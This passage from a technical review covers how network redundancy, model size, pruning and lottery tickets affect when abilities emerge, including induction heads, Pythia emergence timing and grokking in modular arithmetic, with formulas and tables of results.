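| Bell-shaped, 3 bits | 10 of 10 | 81 | 67 | 335 |
| Bell-shaped, 5 bits | 9 of 10 | 258 | 84 | 420 |
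| Bell-shaped, 7 bits | 8 of 10 | 2,744 | 97 | 485 |

(For ordinary units and five bits, the 1994 article gives three successes and a companion paper gives two. Two fits better, because the median is exactly halfway between the fastest and slowest runs.)

The redundant networks needed fewer sweeps in every case, but they used more computation on the easier problems. The medians for the standard networks leave out failed runs. With ordinary units and five bits, most standard networks failed, so the median over all ten runs is more than 30,000 sweeps.

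To see how the copies worked together, Medler and Dawson examined one redundant network that had learned three-bit parity. No copy had solved the task alone. The best one answered five of the eight patterns accurately enough, and another was roughly right but less precise. A third had learned the opposite rule, giving a high output for an even number of ones, and the decision unit reversed its answer with a large negative weight. A fourth gave a high output for every pattern, and the role of the fifth was unclear. This is good evidence that the copies pooled partial solutions, at least in this network, since a search among the copies would have ended with one that could do the task alone.

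In their companion paper, *Using Redundancy to Improve the Performance of Artificial Neural Networks*, Medler and Dawson varied the number of copies from two to eight. Only networks with five copies succeeded in every run on all strings of two to eight bits. On eight-bit strings, going from two copies to five raised successes from four in ten to ten in ten and cut the median number of sweeps from 1,811 to 758. Total computation, measured as sweeps multiplied by copies, stayed about the same (3,622 and 3,790). The reduction in sweeps is much larger than the two-weight model predicts. The larger networks may also have gained from a wider choice of starting weights or an ability to represent more solutions.

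Five copies did not save computation on short strings. For three bits, they cut the median number of sweeps from 1,214 to 587 but used more than twice the computation. The comparison is also flawed because the standard networks started with weights between −1 and 1, while the redundant ones started with weights between −5 and 5. Starting weights clearly affected training. In the 1994 experiment, where the standard networks with ordinary units also started between −5 and 5, they took 2,599 sweeps on the same task and two of them failed.

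The type of unit also mattered when Medler and Dawson trained networks to reproduce a string containing a single 1 after passing it through a very small hidden layer. Using five copies reduced the number of sweeps with both types of unit, but total computation rose with ordinary units and fell with bell-shaped ones. With bell-shaped units and strings of 16 digits, the median fell from 944 sweeps to 95, which took as much computation as 475 sweeps of the standard network.

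### Many neurons, few outputs

Takiyama and Okada (2012), in *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy*, asked why the brain controls movement with far more neurons than there are muscles. In their model, each neuron pushes the hand in its own random direction, and these pushes combine to move the hand. The model has to learn to reach a target after its movements are rotated, as if a computer mouse were turned at an angle.

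They scaled the learning rate with the number of neurons so that adding neurons would not by itself increase the change from one trial to the next. This removed the simplest benefit of adding up copies, but learning was still faster with more neurons.

The remaining benefit came from covering all directions evenly. With only a few neurons, most may happen to push roughly left or right, so the model corrects vertical errors slowly. For neurons of equal strength, the two rates of correction are proportional to

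(1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2

where r is 0 if the directions are perfectly balanced and 1 if all the neurons push along one line. The slower rate limits learning. With random directions, r is typically about 0.28 for ten neurons and 0.03 for 1,000, so the slower rate is about 72% of its maximum with ten neurons and 97% with 1,000. Adding more neurons can then achieve very little, and Takiyama and Okada saw the same levelling off in their simulations.

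Learning speed depended on the number of neurons per output, not on the number of neurons alone. Learning was fastest when each output had many neurons, and it slowed when the number of outputs increased too. The result held in simulations with nonlinear neurons, with connections between neurons and with other learning rules.

This model describes faster gradual learning, not earlier emergence. When only the weights leading into the neurons change, the error falls by a steady percentage from the start, so there is no plateau to shorten. A network with few neurons could also learn almost as fast with a higher learning rate, though it coped less well with noise.

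Takiyama and Okada tested random variation in the neurons' activity and in the changes to their weights, and learning was more stable with more neurons in both cases. This result also depends on scaling, because their model divides each neuron's contribution by the number of neurons, which averages the noise. Suppose eight neurons each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging their outputs reduces the noise to about 0.035, while adding them at full strength raises it to about 0.28. With the higher noise, the researcher may need a lower learning rate to keep training stable, which would offset some of the steps saved by the extra neurons.

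## What happens in language models of different sizes

Most of the experiments on spare heads and duplicated units used small networks and invented tasks, which let researchers change one thing at a time. Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to compare, because a larger model usually has more heads, more layers and wider layers. Larger models acquire some simple abilities in fewer training steps, but size seems to make little difference to how early induction heads form.

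### Four abilities in fifty training runs

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten seeds at each size, which makes fifty training runs. Each ability was tied to one short text that the model had to continue:

- **Copying:** a string appears twice, the second time without its last token, and the model must supply that token.
- **In-context repetition:** the model sees the first part of a word that appeared earlier in the text, such as "atten", and must finish it with "tion".
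- **Pattern completion:** the model continues a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** after a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model must answer "Mary".

In all four tasks, more seeds learned the task at larger sizes, and they learned it at earlier training steps on average. In-context repetition appeared early even in small models. Indirect object identification was harder, and it was often missing from most seeds even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The step at which an ability appeared varied so much between seeds of the same size that a comparison with one run per size could easily have put the sizes in the wrong order.

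The average loss can still fall smoothly as models grow, because it combines many such jumps. Michaud and colleagues built their quantization model of scaling on this idea (the name is unrelated to storing weights at lower precision). In Pythia models, they found separate skills, including continuing a numbered list. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that this skill appears suddenly, and suggest that larger models do better because they pick up such skills sooner.

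### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed when an ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from one checkpoint to another:

1. They took the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it.
2. They ran the text through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the same text through the earlier checkpoint, but forced one head to use its later attention pattern. All the weights stayed as they were, including those that determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.
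4. They noted how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for each head.
5. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together.

They ignored heads whose attention to the first token had grown at every position, because many heads come to attend more to the first token during training, regardless of the text.

Replacing the 16 patterns gave the earlier checkpoint most of the missing ability, and replacing fewer had a weaker effect. In the copying task, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and a head that attended to the token to copy.

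This is good evidence that attention was the last thing missing, since the rest of the earlier network could already produce the right answer. But the two checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart, so something else may have held the model back before then. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same text, which made some improvement likely.

The test shows only what the larger model lacked shortly before it learned to copy, not why it learned earlier than smaller models. To show that spare heads were the cause, researchers would need to compare text-trained models that differ only in their number of heads.

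The behavior of one patched head also fits poorly with the idea of a search that starts from nothing, because training corrected a pattern that already existed. In the sentence about John and Mary, the head already attended strongly to "John" before the ability appeared. Afterwards, it attended mostly to "Mary".

Using a single text for each ability also limits the results. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, the researchers compared the 16 most influential heads for different copying texts. Each pair of texts shared about six of these heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but the number ranged from two to ten. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that emergence times vary between texts because a model learns separately how to copy and when to copy. They tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters and leave open whether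 more sophisticated abilities behave the same way.

The timing can change even when model size stays the same. Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data before the ordinary text, using either nested brackets or patterns produced by simple grid-based rules. With both kinds, in-context repetition tended to appear earlier, even after they counted the extra tokens. Pattern completion did not consistently benefit. They used only four seeds, which is few for abilities whose timing varies so much.

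### Competition between common and rare tasks

A larger model might learn more because it is better at keeping what it has learned. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that common tasks and rare tasks compete for the same weights. In a small model, training on common tasks keeps overwriting the little the model has learned about rare ones.

They first studied a simple linear network that learns 32 tasks at once. Each task depends on several features of the input, some more important than others. The network has to squeeze everything it uses into N numbers, where N is its width. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

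utility = how often the task occurs × how important the feature is to the task

Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. In both, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A network of width 4 will learn nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, although it could easily learn that task if trained on it alone. A network of width 5 will learn the rare task's main feature.

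A wide network can also retain what it learns from a rare example until the next one arrives, because once it has learned the common tasks well, training on them changes its weights only slightly. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in a single batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of it and built on it.

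Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of a task that such text would hardly ever contain. They gave each of 100 tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these tokens followed by a third, which showed either whether the first value was smaller than the second or the sum of the two values modulo 100. They trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

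The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at lower frequencies, and they could also answer pairs that were not in their training data. Inserting 100 examples in every hundredth batch led to a higher loss than inserting one in every batch, although the total was the same.

Huang and colleagues also measured interference in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They calculated the cosine similarity between the weight changes that training on ordinary text would produce and those that training on the task would produce. A similarity of 1 means that both push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was almost exactly 0 in the billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. A positive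 similarity could in principle help the task, but the value varied widely from batch to batch, and they attribute it to chance collisions.

Their explanation and the idea of a parallel search by spare heads lead to different predictions:

| | Parallel search | Competition between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, much longer training | Should succeed eventually | Fails if the model is too narrow |
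| Different seeds | Very different dates | Similar results |
| Rare examples arriving in bunches | No obvious effect | Slower learning |
| Substitute for a larger model | More steps or more seeds | More frequent examples |

The wide scatter between Pythia seeds fits the search explanation better, while the effect of bunching fits the competition explanation. Training the failed Pythia seeds for longer would be a useful test, because late successes would count against the idea that those models were too narrow.

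When a batch contained the comparison task, the overall weight change from that batch was closer to the task's direction in the language model with one billion parameters than in the one with 300 million, with a similarity of 0.08 compared with 0.04. The number of heads can't explain this difference, because both models have 16 layers with 16 heads in each. The larger model has twice as many neurons per layer, so a search among neurons could still explain it.

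Huang and colleagues' theory is mainly about what a model has learned by the end of training, and they do not present competition as a complete account of scaling. However, they also found that the larger language models were faster to develop the internal features needed for the tasks.

### When induction heads form

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for larger models comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues saw these heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in models of many sizes. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th before this period, and about 0.4 below it afterward, at every size. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so they could have missed modest differences in timing.

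In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most of the models developed induction heads soon after two billion tokens, or about 950 steps. The heads that supply the name in sentences like the one about John and Mary appeared between two and eight billion tokens at every size. There were no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so two models could appear to form induction heads at the same time even if one took little more than half as many steps as the other.

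Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the timing more closely. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, saving 30 checkpoints of each, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. For each of the 35 models in their analysis, they plotted how strongly the best head behaved like an induction head, then marked the point where the curve began to rise. The following formula predicted that point well:

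steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%, so the direction of the effect depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens.

Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. A model ten times larger is estimated to need 0.6% fewer steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% fewer to 33% more. This rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The Pythia models account for most of the range in size, but their timing is the least precise. The formula predicts about 400 steps for their batch size and sequence length, which falls between the checkpoints at 256 and 512.

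Aoyama and colleagues' own models have 16, 144 and 384 heads in total. The largest did not form induction heads far sooner than the smallest, though it should have if each head had an independent chance of becoming one, as the simple formula for many attempts assumes. Eight heads per layer may have been enough that adding more made little difference. The heads may also all have depended on the same earlier change, such as a first-layer head learning to mark the previous token.

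An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports this second explanation. They made induction heads easier to build by altering the transformer so that each head could match a token partly by the token before it, without needing a separate head to pass that information on. Induction heads then formed earlier in models with two or more layers, and they also formed in one-layer models, where they had not formed before. Increasing model size alone did not change when they formed.

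Two results from synthetic tasks carried over poorly to text. Longer sequences delayed learning in the key–value task of Zucchet and colleagues, but Aoyama and colleagues found that in text they made induction heads appear earlier, measured in training steps. Longer passages make the right token harder to find, but they also contain more repeated word pairs and give the model more tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of short passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads develop faster once they had begun to form, but it did not significantly change when they began.

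The role of batch size is also unsettled. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that three models with different batch sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 steps, despite having seen different numbers of tokens. If the formula for induction heads applied to copying, increasing the batch from 32 to 128 sequences should have cut the number of steps by about 40%.

### Why the results differ

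Copying is a separate achievement from forming an induction head. Some small Pythia models never completed the copying text used by Baherwani and colleagues, yet induction heads form early even in the 70-million-parameter model. Baherwani and colleagues required the right token to be the model's most likely answer, whereas Aoyama and colleagues marked the point where a head first began to attend to the right place. Larger models could reach that point at the same step as small ones and still begin answering correctly sooner.

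Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether their models predicted the right token in repeated random sequences. Accuracy rose slightly later than attention did, and size again had no significant effect. But this time the interval for a model ten times larger ran from 35% fewer steps to 44% more, so an advantage like the one in the Pythia experiments is still possible.

Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on four tasks and found that, beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. That size was about 70 million parameters for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 160 million for completing a range of years with a later year. For indirect object identification, models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as fast as the model with 160 million.

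Baherwani and colleagues tested models only up to 410 million parameters, so their models mostly fall in the range where size still helped. Both explanations for the advantage of size are consistent with a limit, because extra heads bring diminishing returns in a parallel search and extra width stops helping once a model has room for the task. Neither explains why the two largest models would be slower.

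Size continues to help with other abilities. *Pythia* (2023) reports accuracy at training step 93,000 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, as 21% at 70 million parameters, 50% at 410 million and 68% at 12 billion. LAMBADA requires a broad mixture of skills, some of them probably rare, so accuracy may keep improving with size well past the point where the simplest skills stop improving.

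### Steps and computation in Pythia

All Pythia models use the same batch size, so multiplying parameters by steps roughly compares their computation. Suppose the smallest model acquires an ability only at the end of its training. The table gives the step by which each larger model must acquire it to use no more computation than the smallest model.

| Parameters | Latest step for equal computation |
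|---|---|
| 14 million | 143,000 |
| 31 million | 64,600 |
| 70 million | 28,600 |
| 160 million | 12,500 |
| 410 million | 4,900 |

The largest of these models has to learn in about a 29th of the steps that the smallest one takes, and in 39% of the steps that the 160-million-parameter model takes.

Failed runs change this calculation less than one might expect, because a small model takes little compute to train. Ten complete runs at 14 million parameters use about as much compute as the first 48,800 steps of one run at 410 million. If at least one small run in ten succeeds, and the large model needs more steps than that, training ten small models and keeping one that works uses less compute.

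Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much computation the smallest models use. In the 50-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, about 39 million weights belong to the table that represents each of the 50,257 tokens as 768 numbers. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no computation, but using the table again to score possible next tokens takes much more.

Small models clearly need less computation to form induction heads. If the heads form at about the same step at every size, the 6.9-billion-parameter model uses roughly 99 times as much computation to form them as the 70-million-parameter model. The 6.9-billion-parameter model learns indirect object identification at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model, but uses about 43 times as much computation. On LAMBADA, the 12-billion-parameter model had a large lead at step 93,000, but by then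 it had used about 170 times as much computation as the smallest model tested.

These ratios mean little when the small model can never learn the task. Huang and colleagues suggest that in that case, adding examples of a rare task may be more efficient than training a larger model. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 5% to 8% moves its best feature from fifth place to fourth, so the network of width 4 can learn that task too.

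## Why pruned and small networks sometimes generalise sooner

A pruned network can grok far sooner than the network it came from, and some small networks generalise (do well on unseen examples) as soon as they fit their training examples. This is surprising because pruning leaves fewer heads, neurons and connections that could become part of a solution, and smaller language models usually succeed later or not at all.

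Pruning may keep a useful structure that the full network took a long time to learn. Alternatively, a smaller network may have less capacity to memorise, so memorisation would compete less with a general solution. The first explanation fits pruned networks better, while the second explains more about networks that are small from the start.

### Winning tickets

The standard way to find a winning ticket comes from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*:

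1. Give a network random starting weights.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values from step 1, and train the smaller network on its own.

In the iterative version, the researcher repeats the last three steps, usually removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the original weights.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a network with 266,000 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They measured learning speed by the training step at which the loss on held-out examples was lowest. The ticket with 21% of the weights reached that point in 38% fewer steps than the full network. Heavier pruning slowed learning again, and the ticket with 3.6% of the weights learned no faster than the full network. The speedup was larger in small image-recognition networks, where the best tickets reached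 their lowest loss up to 3.5 times sooner.

This measure is not an emergence time, because no ability crosses a threshold. The tickets' early minimum is unlikely to mean that they started to overfit sooner, since they were also slightly more accurate than the full network at their minimum.

Small size alone did not speed up learning. When Frankle and Carbin kept the connections of the 21% ticket but gave them new random starting weights, the network needed 2.5 times as many steps as the ticket, or about 56% more than the full network. Randomly chosen subnetworks also learned more slowly the smaller they were. A ticket therefore needs both the right connections and the right starting weights, much like the five lucky neurons that Edelman and colleagues found in sparse parity.

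Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets. If they are right, spare weights make it more likely that a good subnetwork exists, and pruning then isolates it.

### Tickets cut before and after grokking

Minegishi and colleagues applied the procedure to grokking. They trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 67, using 40% of 2,211 sums for training and the rest for testing. The network memorised its training sums early but did not fully generalise to the unseen ones until about epoch 25,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). They then removed 60% of the weights, reset the others and trained the ticket.

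The ticket's accuracy on unseen sums rose at nearly the same time as the full network's accuracy on its training sums, so most of the delay disappeared. The same pattern appeared in a one-layer transformer and on other tasks, including sparse parity and handwritten digits.

Whether a ticket fully generalised depended on when it was cut. Minegishi and colleagues cut tickets every 2,000 epochs. Those cut before epoch 25,000 never fully generalised, and their accuracy on unseen sums matched what the full network had achieved when they were cut. Later tickets reached perfect accuracy with little delay. This is strong evidence for the structure explanation, because early and late tickets had the same number of weights. If less room to memorise were enough, the early tickets should have fully generalised too.

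Removing between 10% and 70% of the weights made the network generalise sooner, though removing 30% helped only a little. With 90% removed, the network could not generalise. The ratio t_gen/t_mem was lowest at 70%.

That ratio is low partly because memorisation is slower, not only because generalisation is earlier. Minegishi and colleagues take this slower memorisation as a sign that a ticket doesn't simply speed up all learning. It also fits the capacity explanation, because memorising should be harder with fewer weights.

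### What the controls rule out

A ticket differs from the full network in more than its structure. It has fewer weights, and its starting weights are smaller in total because most of them are now zero. Minegishi and colleagues tested both differences:

- **Total weight:** They shrank all the starting weights of a full network until their total size matched the ticket's. They did this once for the sum of squares and once for the sum of absolute values. Both networks took much longer than the ticket to generalise.
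- **Number of weights:** They removed the same share of weights before any training, either at random or with one of three established methods for choosing them (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow). None of these networks generalised sooner than the full one, and the established methods sometimes did worse than random removal.

They credit the remaining difference to good structure. In a network that has learned modular addition, each neuron's weights rise and fall like a wave across the numbers from 0 to 66. Part of the evidence is that the ticket had developed these waves by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random.

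However, "structure" here covers both the pattern of connections and the starting values of the surviving weights. The two controls do not separate these, and in Frankle and Carbin's experiments a good pattern lost its advantage when the weights were given new starting values.

The pattern can also carry a lot of information from the first run. In the network's first two weight matrices alone, recording which 60% of the 57,500 weights to remove takes about 56,000 bits, while a list of the answers to all 2,211 sums would take only about 13,400. The ticket begins its second run with untrained weights, but those weights were selected after the network had already been trained once, so in that sense it is not starting from scratch.

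### Pruning as a way of learning

If choosing weights can carry a solution, pruning alone should be able to turn a network that has memorised into one that generalises. Minegishi and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called edge-popup, which leaves every weight at its current value and learns which ones to use:

1. Give each weight a random score.
2. Run the network using only the weights with the highest scores.
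3. Raise or lower each score according to whether using that weight would reduce the loss.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The experiments started from a network that had memorised its training sums. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen sums for edge-popup, ordinary training with weight decay, and a combination of the two.

| Epoch | Ordinary training | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
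| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Pruning alone brought accuracy to 92%, so a network that has memorised already contains weights that can solve most unseen sums. But pruning alone was not faster than ordinary training, which had overtaken it by epoch 1,000. Adding pruning to ordinary training made a noticeable difference only at epoch 600, and even that lead is uncertain because the results of ordinary training varied widely at that point, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

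The memorising network may also have built part of the general solution before pruning began. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, followed a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. They calculated the loss using only the waves in its output that belong to the general solution. This loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before accuracy on unseen sums reached 95%. Edge-popup may therefore uncover a partly finished solution by removing weights that interfere with it.

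Minegishi and colleagues also found that a ticket with 81% of its weights removed could generalise without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay helps a network find a good structure and is unnecessary once the structure is there. Removing that many weights also makes memorising harder, which could contribute to the result.

### The cost of finding a ticket

A grokked ticket exists only after the full network has grokked, so the ability appears no earlier if training time is counted from the start of the first run.

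Suppose the ticket then needs 2,000 epochs. With 40% of the weights, each epoch takes about 40% as much computation as one for the full network, so the second run adds the equivalent of 800 epochs to the original 25,000. The ticket can therefore save computation only if someone uses it more than once. Frankle and Carbin raise the possibility of reusing a ticket for other tasks.

Iterative pruning costs more. To get the ticket with 21% of the weights, a researcher trains seven networks, each 20% smaller than the one before. If removed weights cost nothing, the seven runs take

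1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ ≈ 4

times as much computation as training the full network once. If the computer still multiplies by the zeros, they take seven times as much. Pruning once, after a single run, avoids most of this cost. Frankle and Carbin found that tickets made this way also learned faster than the full digit-reading network when they kept between about 18% and 68% of the weights, but tickets from iterative pruning were faster still.

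### When a network becomes prunable

Training would take less computation if researchers could prune a network partway through its first run and continue without resetting the weights. *On the Relationship Between Model Training Dynamics and Early Pruning Periods* reports a period before the end of training in which this works for image-recognition networks. Some could lose up to 90% of their weights early in training without a significant fall in accuracy. If someone removed 90% of the weights 30% of the way through, and computation fell in proportion, the whole run would take 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the usual computation. However, this doesn't bring forward an ability that the network acquires before pruning.

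In grokking, a network becomes easy to compress only around the time it generalises. Mehendale and Chopra measured this by simplifying one weight matrix at a time. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, called singular directions, that can be ranked by strength. They kept only the strongest directions and counted how many the transformer needed to keep its outputs within 10% of the originals:

| Time | Directions needed in each matrix |
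|---|---|
| 3,000 steps before accuracy reached 95% | 27 to 53 |
| When accuracy reached 95% | 11 to 17 |
| 3,000 steps later | 9 to 14 |

The matrices have 97 or 128 directions in total. Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy is more common but can mislead, because as a network grows more confident, it can lose more directions before any answer changes, even if its outputs still depend on them. In a network without attention that was trained on squared error, the number needed to preserve accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 soon after grokking, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122.

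A network can also generalise long before it can be pruned to a few connections. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a network to calculate the shortest distances between points in a graph, as a route planner does with a road map. The network had 18,240 connections and was trained with a penalty on the sum of its weights' absolute values. It did well on unseen graphs after about 1,000 epochs. By the end of training, ten connections were enough to match the whole network's results, but those ten did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000.

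At epoch 1,000 the network used a larger circuit, and further training removed the connections it no longer needed. He and colleagues found that the early circuit depended on these connections, so they were not leftovers from memorisation. In another version of the experiment, the smallest circuit did not appear until about epoch 18,000. A network that does well on unseen examples may therefore not be ready for heavy pruning.

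### Competition between memorising and general solutions

The capacity explanation starts from the idea that a network can fit its training examples in more than one way. In modular addition, it can store the answer to each training sum. It can also learn a method that works for every sum, by treating numbers as angles on a circle. For an angle w per unit, the network can combine waves for the two inputs using

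cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching formula for the sine. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and a full turn of the circle returns to the start, as modular addition requires. The same few waves serve for all the sums.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that a network learns the memorising circuit quickly and the general one slowly, but that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights to give an equally confident answer. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit.

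The two-weight model from earlier shows why. Suppose each circuit has two weights, u and v, and an output of q × u × v, where q measures its efficiency. The smallest weights that give an output of 1 are u = v = 1/√q, so the sum of their squares is 2/q. Let q be 1 for the memorising circuit and 4 for the general one:

| Source of the output | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|
| All from memorising | 2.00 |
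| Half from each | 1.25 |
| All from the general circuit | 0.50 |

All three networks give the same answers on the training examples, but weight decay keeps moving the network down the table because each shift towards the general circuit gives the same output with smaller weights. The network improves on unseen examples as the general circuit produces more of the output.

A memorising circuit has to store more answers as the training set grows, while the general circuit can stay the same. With very few examples, memorising may need smaller weights than the general circuit does, and weight decay will then favour it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* therefore limits its claim to training sets that are large enough.

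The evidence for weight decay is mixed. In the transformer that Mehendale and Chopra studied, 14 of the first 15 seeds grokked within 25,000 steps at a weight decay of 1.0, but none of six did at 0.1 or 0.3. But their network without attention grokked after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and after 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that a penalty on squared weights was not enough to produce grokking in recovering a signal with few non-zero values or in factorising a low-rank matrix. Efficiency under weight decay can therefore only be part of the explanation.

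### Small networks memorise slowly

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that speed matters more in this competition than a small network's limited capacity to memorise. The researchers trained transformers of many widths on division modulo a prime number p. To estimate how much each size could store, they also trained them on random answers, which a network can only memorise. Even when small transformers had enough capacity to store all the training answers, they learned the rule first and generalised without delay.

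The researchers fitted a formula to each process, where P is the number of parameters:

epochs to generalise = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × P^−1.11

epochs to memorise = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here f is the number of bits in the training answers divided by the number of bits the network can store, which they estimated at 0.785 per parameter. Doubling the number of parameters halves f, so memorisation speeds up enormously in small networks and only a little in large ones. For p = 97, the formulas give:

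| Parameters | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise | Parameters × epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 366 | about 6,000 | 29 million |
| 200,000 | 132 | 62 | 26 million |
| 1 million | 22 | 5 | 22 million |

The smallest network shows no grokking, because it generalises long before it could have memorised. It is the best of the three if they are judged by the delay between memorising and generalising, but it takes about 16 times as many epochs as the largest one to generalise. It doesn't save computation either, because the exponent of −1.11 means that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces total computation by about 22%.

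That last figure is uncertain, since an exponent of −1 would make the computation equal at every size. The averages behind the formulas also leave out runs that never succeeded. The delay began, on average, in networks about a third smaller than the size at which the measured times crossed. It is clearer that making a network smaller can remove the delay after memorisation while making generalisation come later.

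### A small transformer that skips a shortcut

The competing solution need not be memorisation. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on a puzzle with two possible rules. In one, the third item repeats the first, so "cat dog cat, sun moon" should continue with "sun". In the other, it repeats the second, so "cat dog dog, sun moon" should continue with "moon". The network has to infer the rule from the first three items. (The real puzzles used arbitrary tokens.)

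When there are only 50 different tokens, a large transformer first solves the puzzles using statistics about individual tokens. This also works on new puzzles, so test accuracy doesn't show whether the network represents the rule. To test this, Li and Webb changed the network's internal activity at the third item, subtracting the average for one rule and adding the average for the other. The flip rate is the share of puzzles in which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires.

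One experiment compared a 12-layer transformer with 85.9 million parameters to a two-layer one with 0.53 million. When accuracy first settled above 95%, the flip rate was 0% in the large network and 96% in the small one. The large network took about 6.5 times as many steps to begin representing the rule as it took to reach that accuracy. In the small network, accuracy and flip rate rose together, without a statistical phase.

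The small network still took more steps than the large one to solve the puzzles, so the ability to give correct answers appeared earlier in the large network. The internal rule would appear earlier in the small network only if that network needed fewer than 6.5 times as many steps as the large one took to reach 95% accuracy. The small network has a clear advantage in total computation for both correct answers and the internal rule. It has 162 times fewer parameters, so it uses less computation unless it needs roughly 162 times as many steps.

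Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. This is plausible, but they compared only two networks, which also differ in depth, width and number of heads. Weight decay can't explain why the large network eventually changed its method, because Li and Webb trained without it. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and that may have put the statistical solution at a disadvantage.

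More varied data had the same effect as a smaller network. With at least 500 different tokens, the large transformer already had a flip rate close to 100% when it reached 95% accuracy. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Researchers can therefore remove the shortcut without giving up the large network's speed.

Li and Webb also reduced the number of separate weights by making each layer use one matrix for its queries, keys and values. The flip rate still reached 100%, but they measured it only at the end of training, so the result doesn't show when the ability emerged.

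### Limiting the rank of a network

Limiting the rank of a weight matrix, which is its number of independent directions, also limits a network's capacity. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that in grokking, a network first memorises, and weight decay then pushes it towards low-rank weights and so towards generalising. If low rank helps, imposing it from the start should make grokking happen sooner.

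Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones, A and B. If A has r columns and B has r rows, the product has rank at most r. Splitting a matrix changes how it trains even when r is too large to limit the rank, so they compared each rank-limited matrix with a split matrix at full rank.

The table gives their results for the transformer, with five seeds per row. The last column, calculated for this report, counts each failed run as 25,000 steps, the length of their main transformer runs, so its values are lower bounds wherever runs failed.

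| Matrix and rank limit | Runs that grokked | Average step, successful runs | Average step, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split, no limit | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Weights into neurons, split, no limit | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 14,100 |
| Weights into neurons, 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 14,350 |
| Weights into neurons, 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 18,050 |
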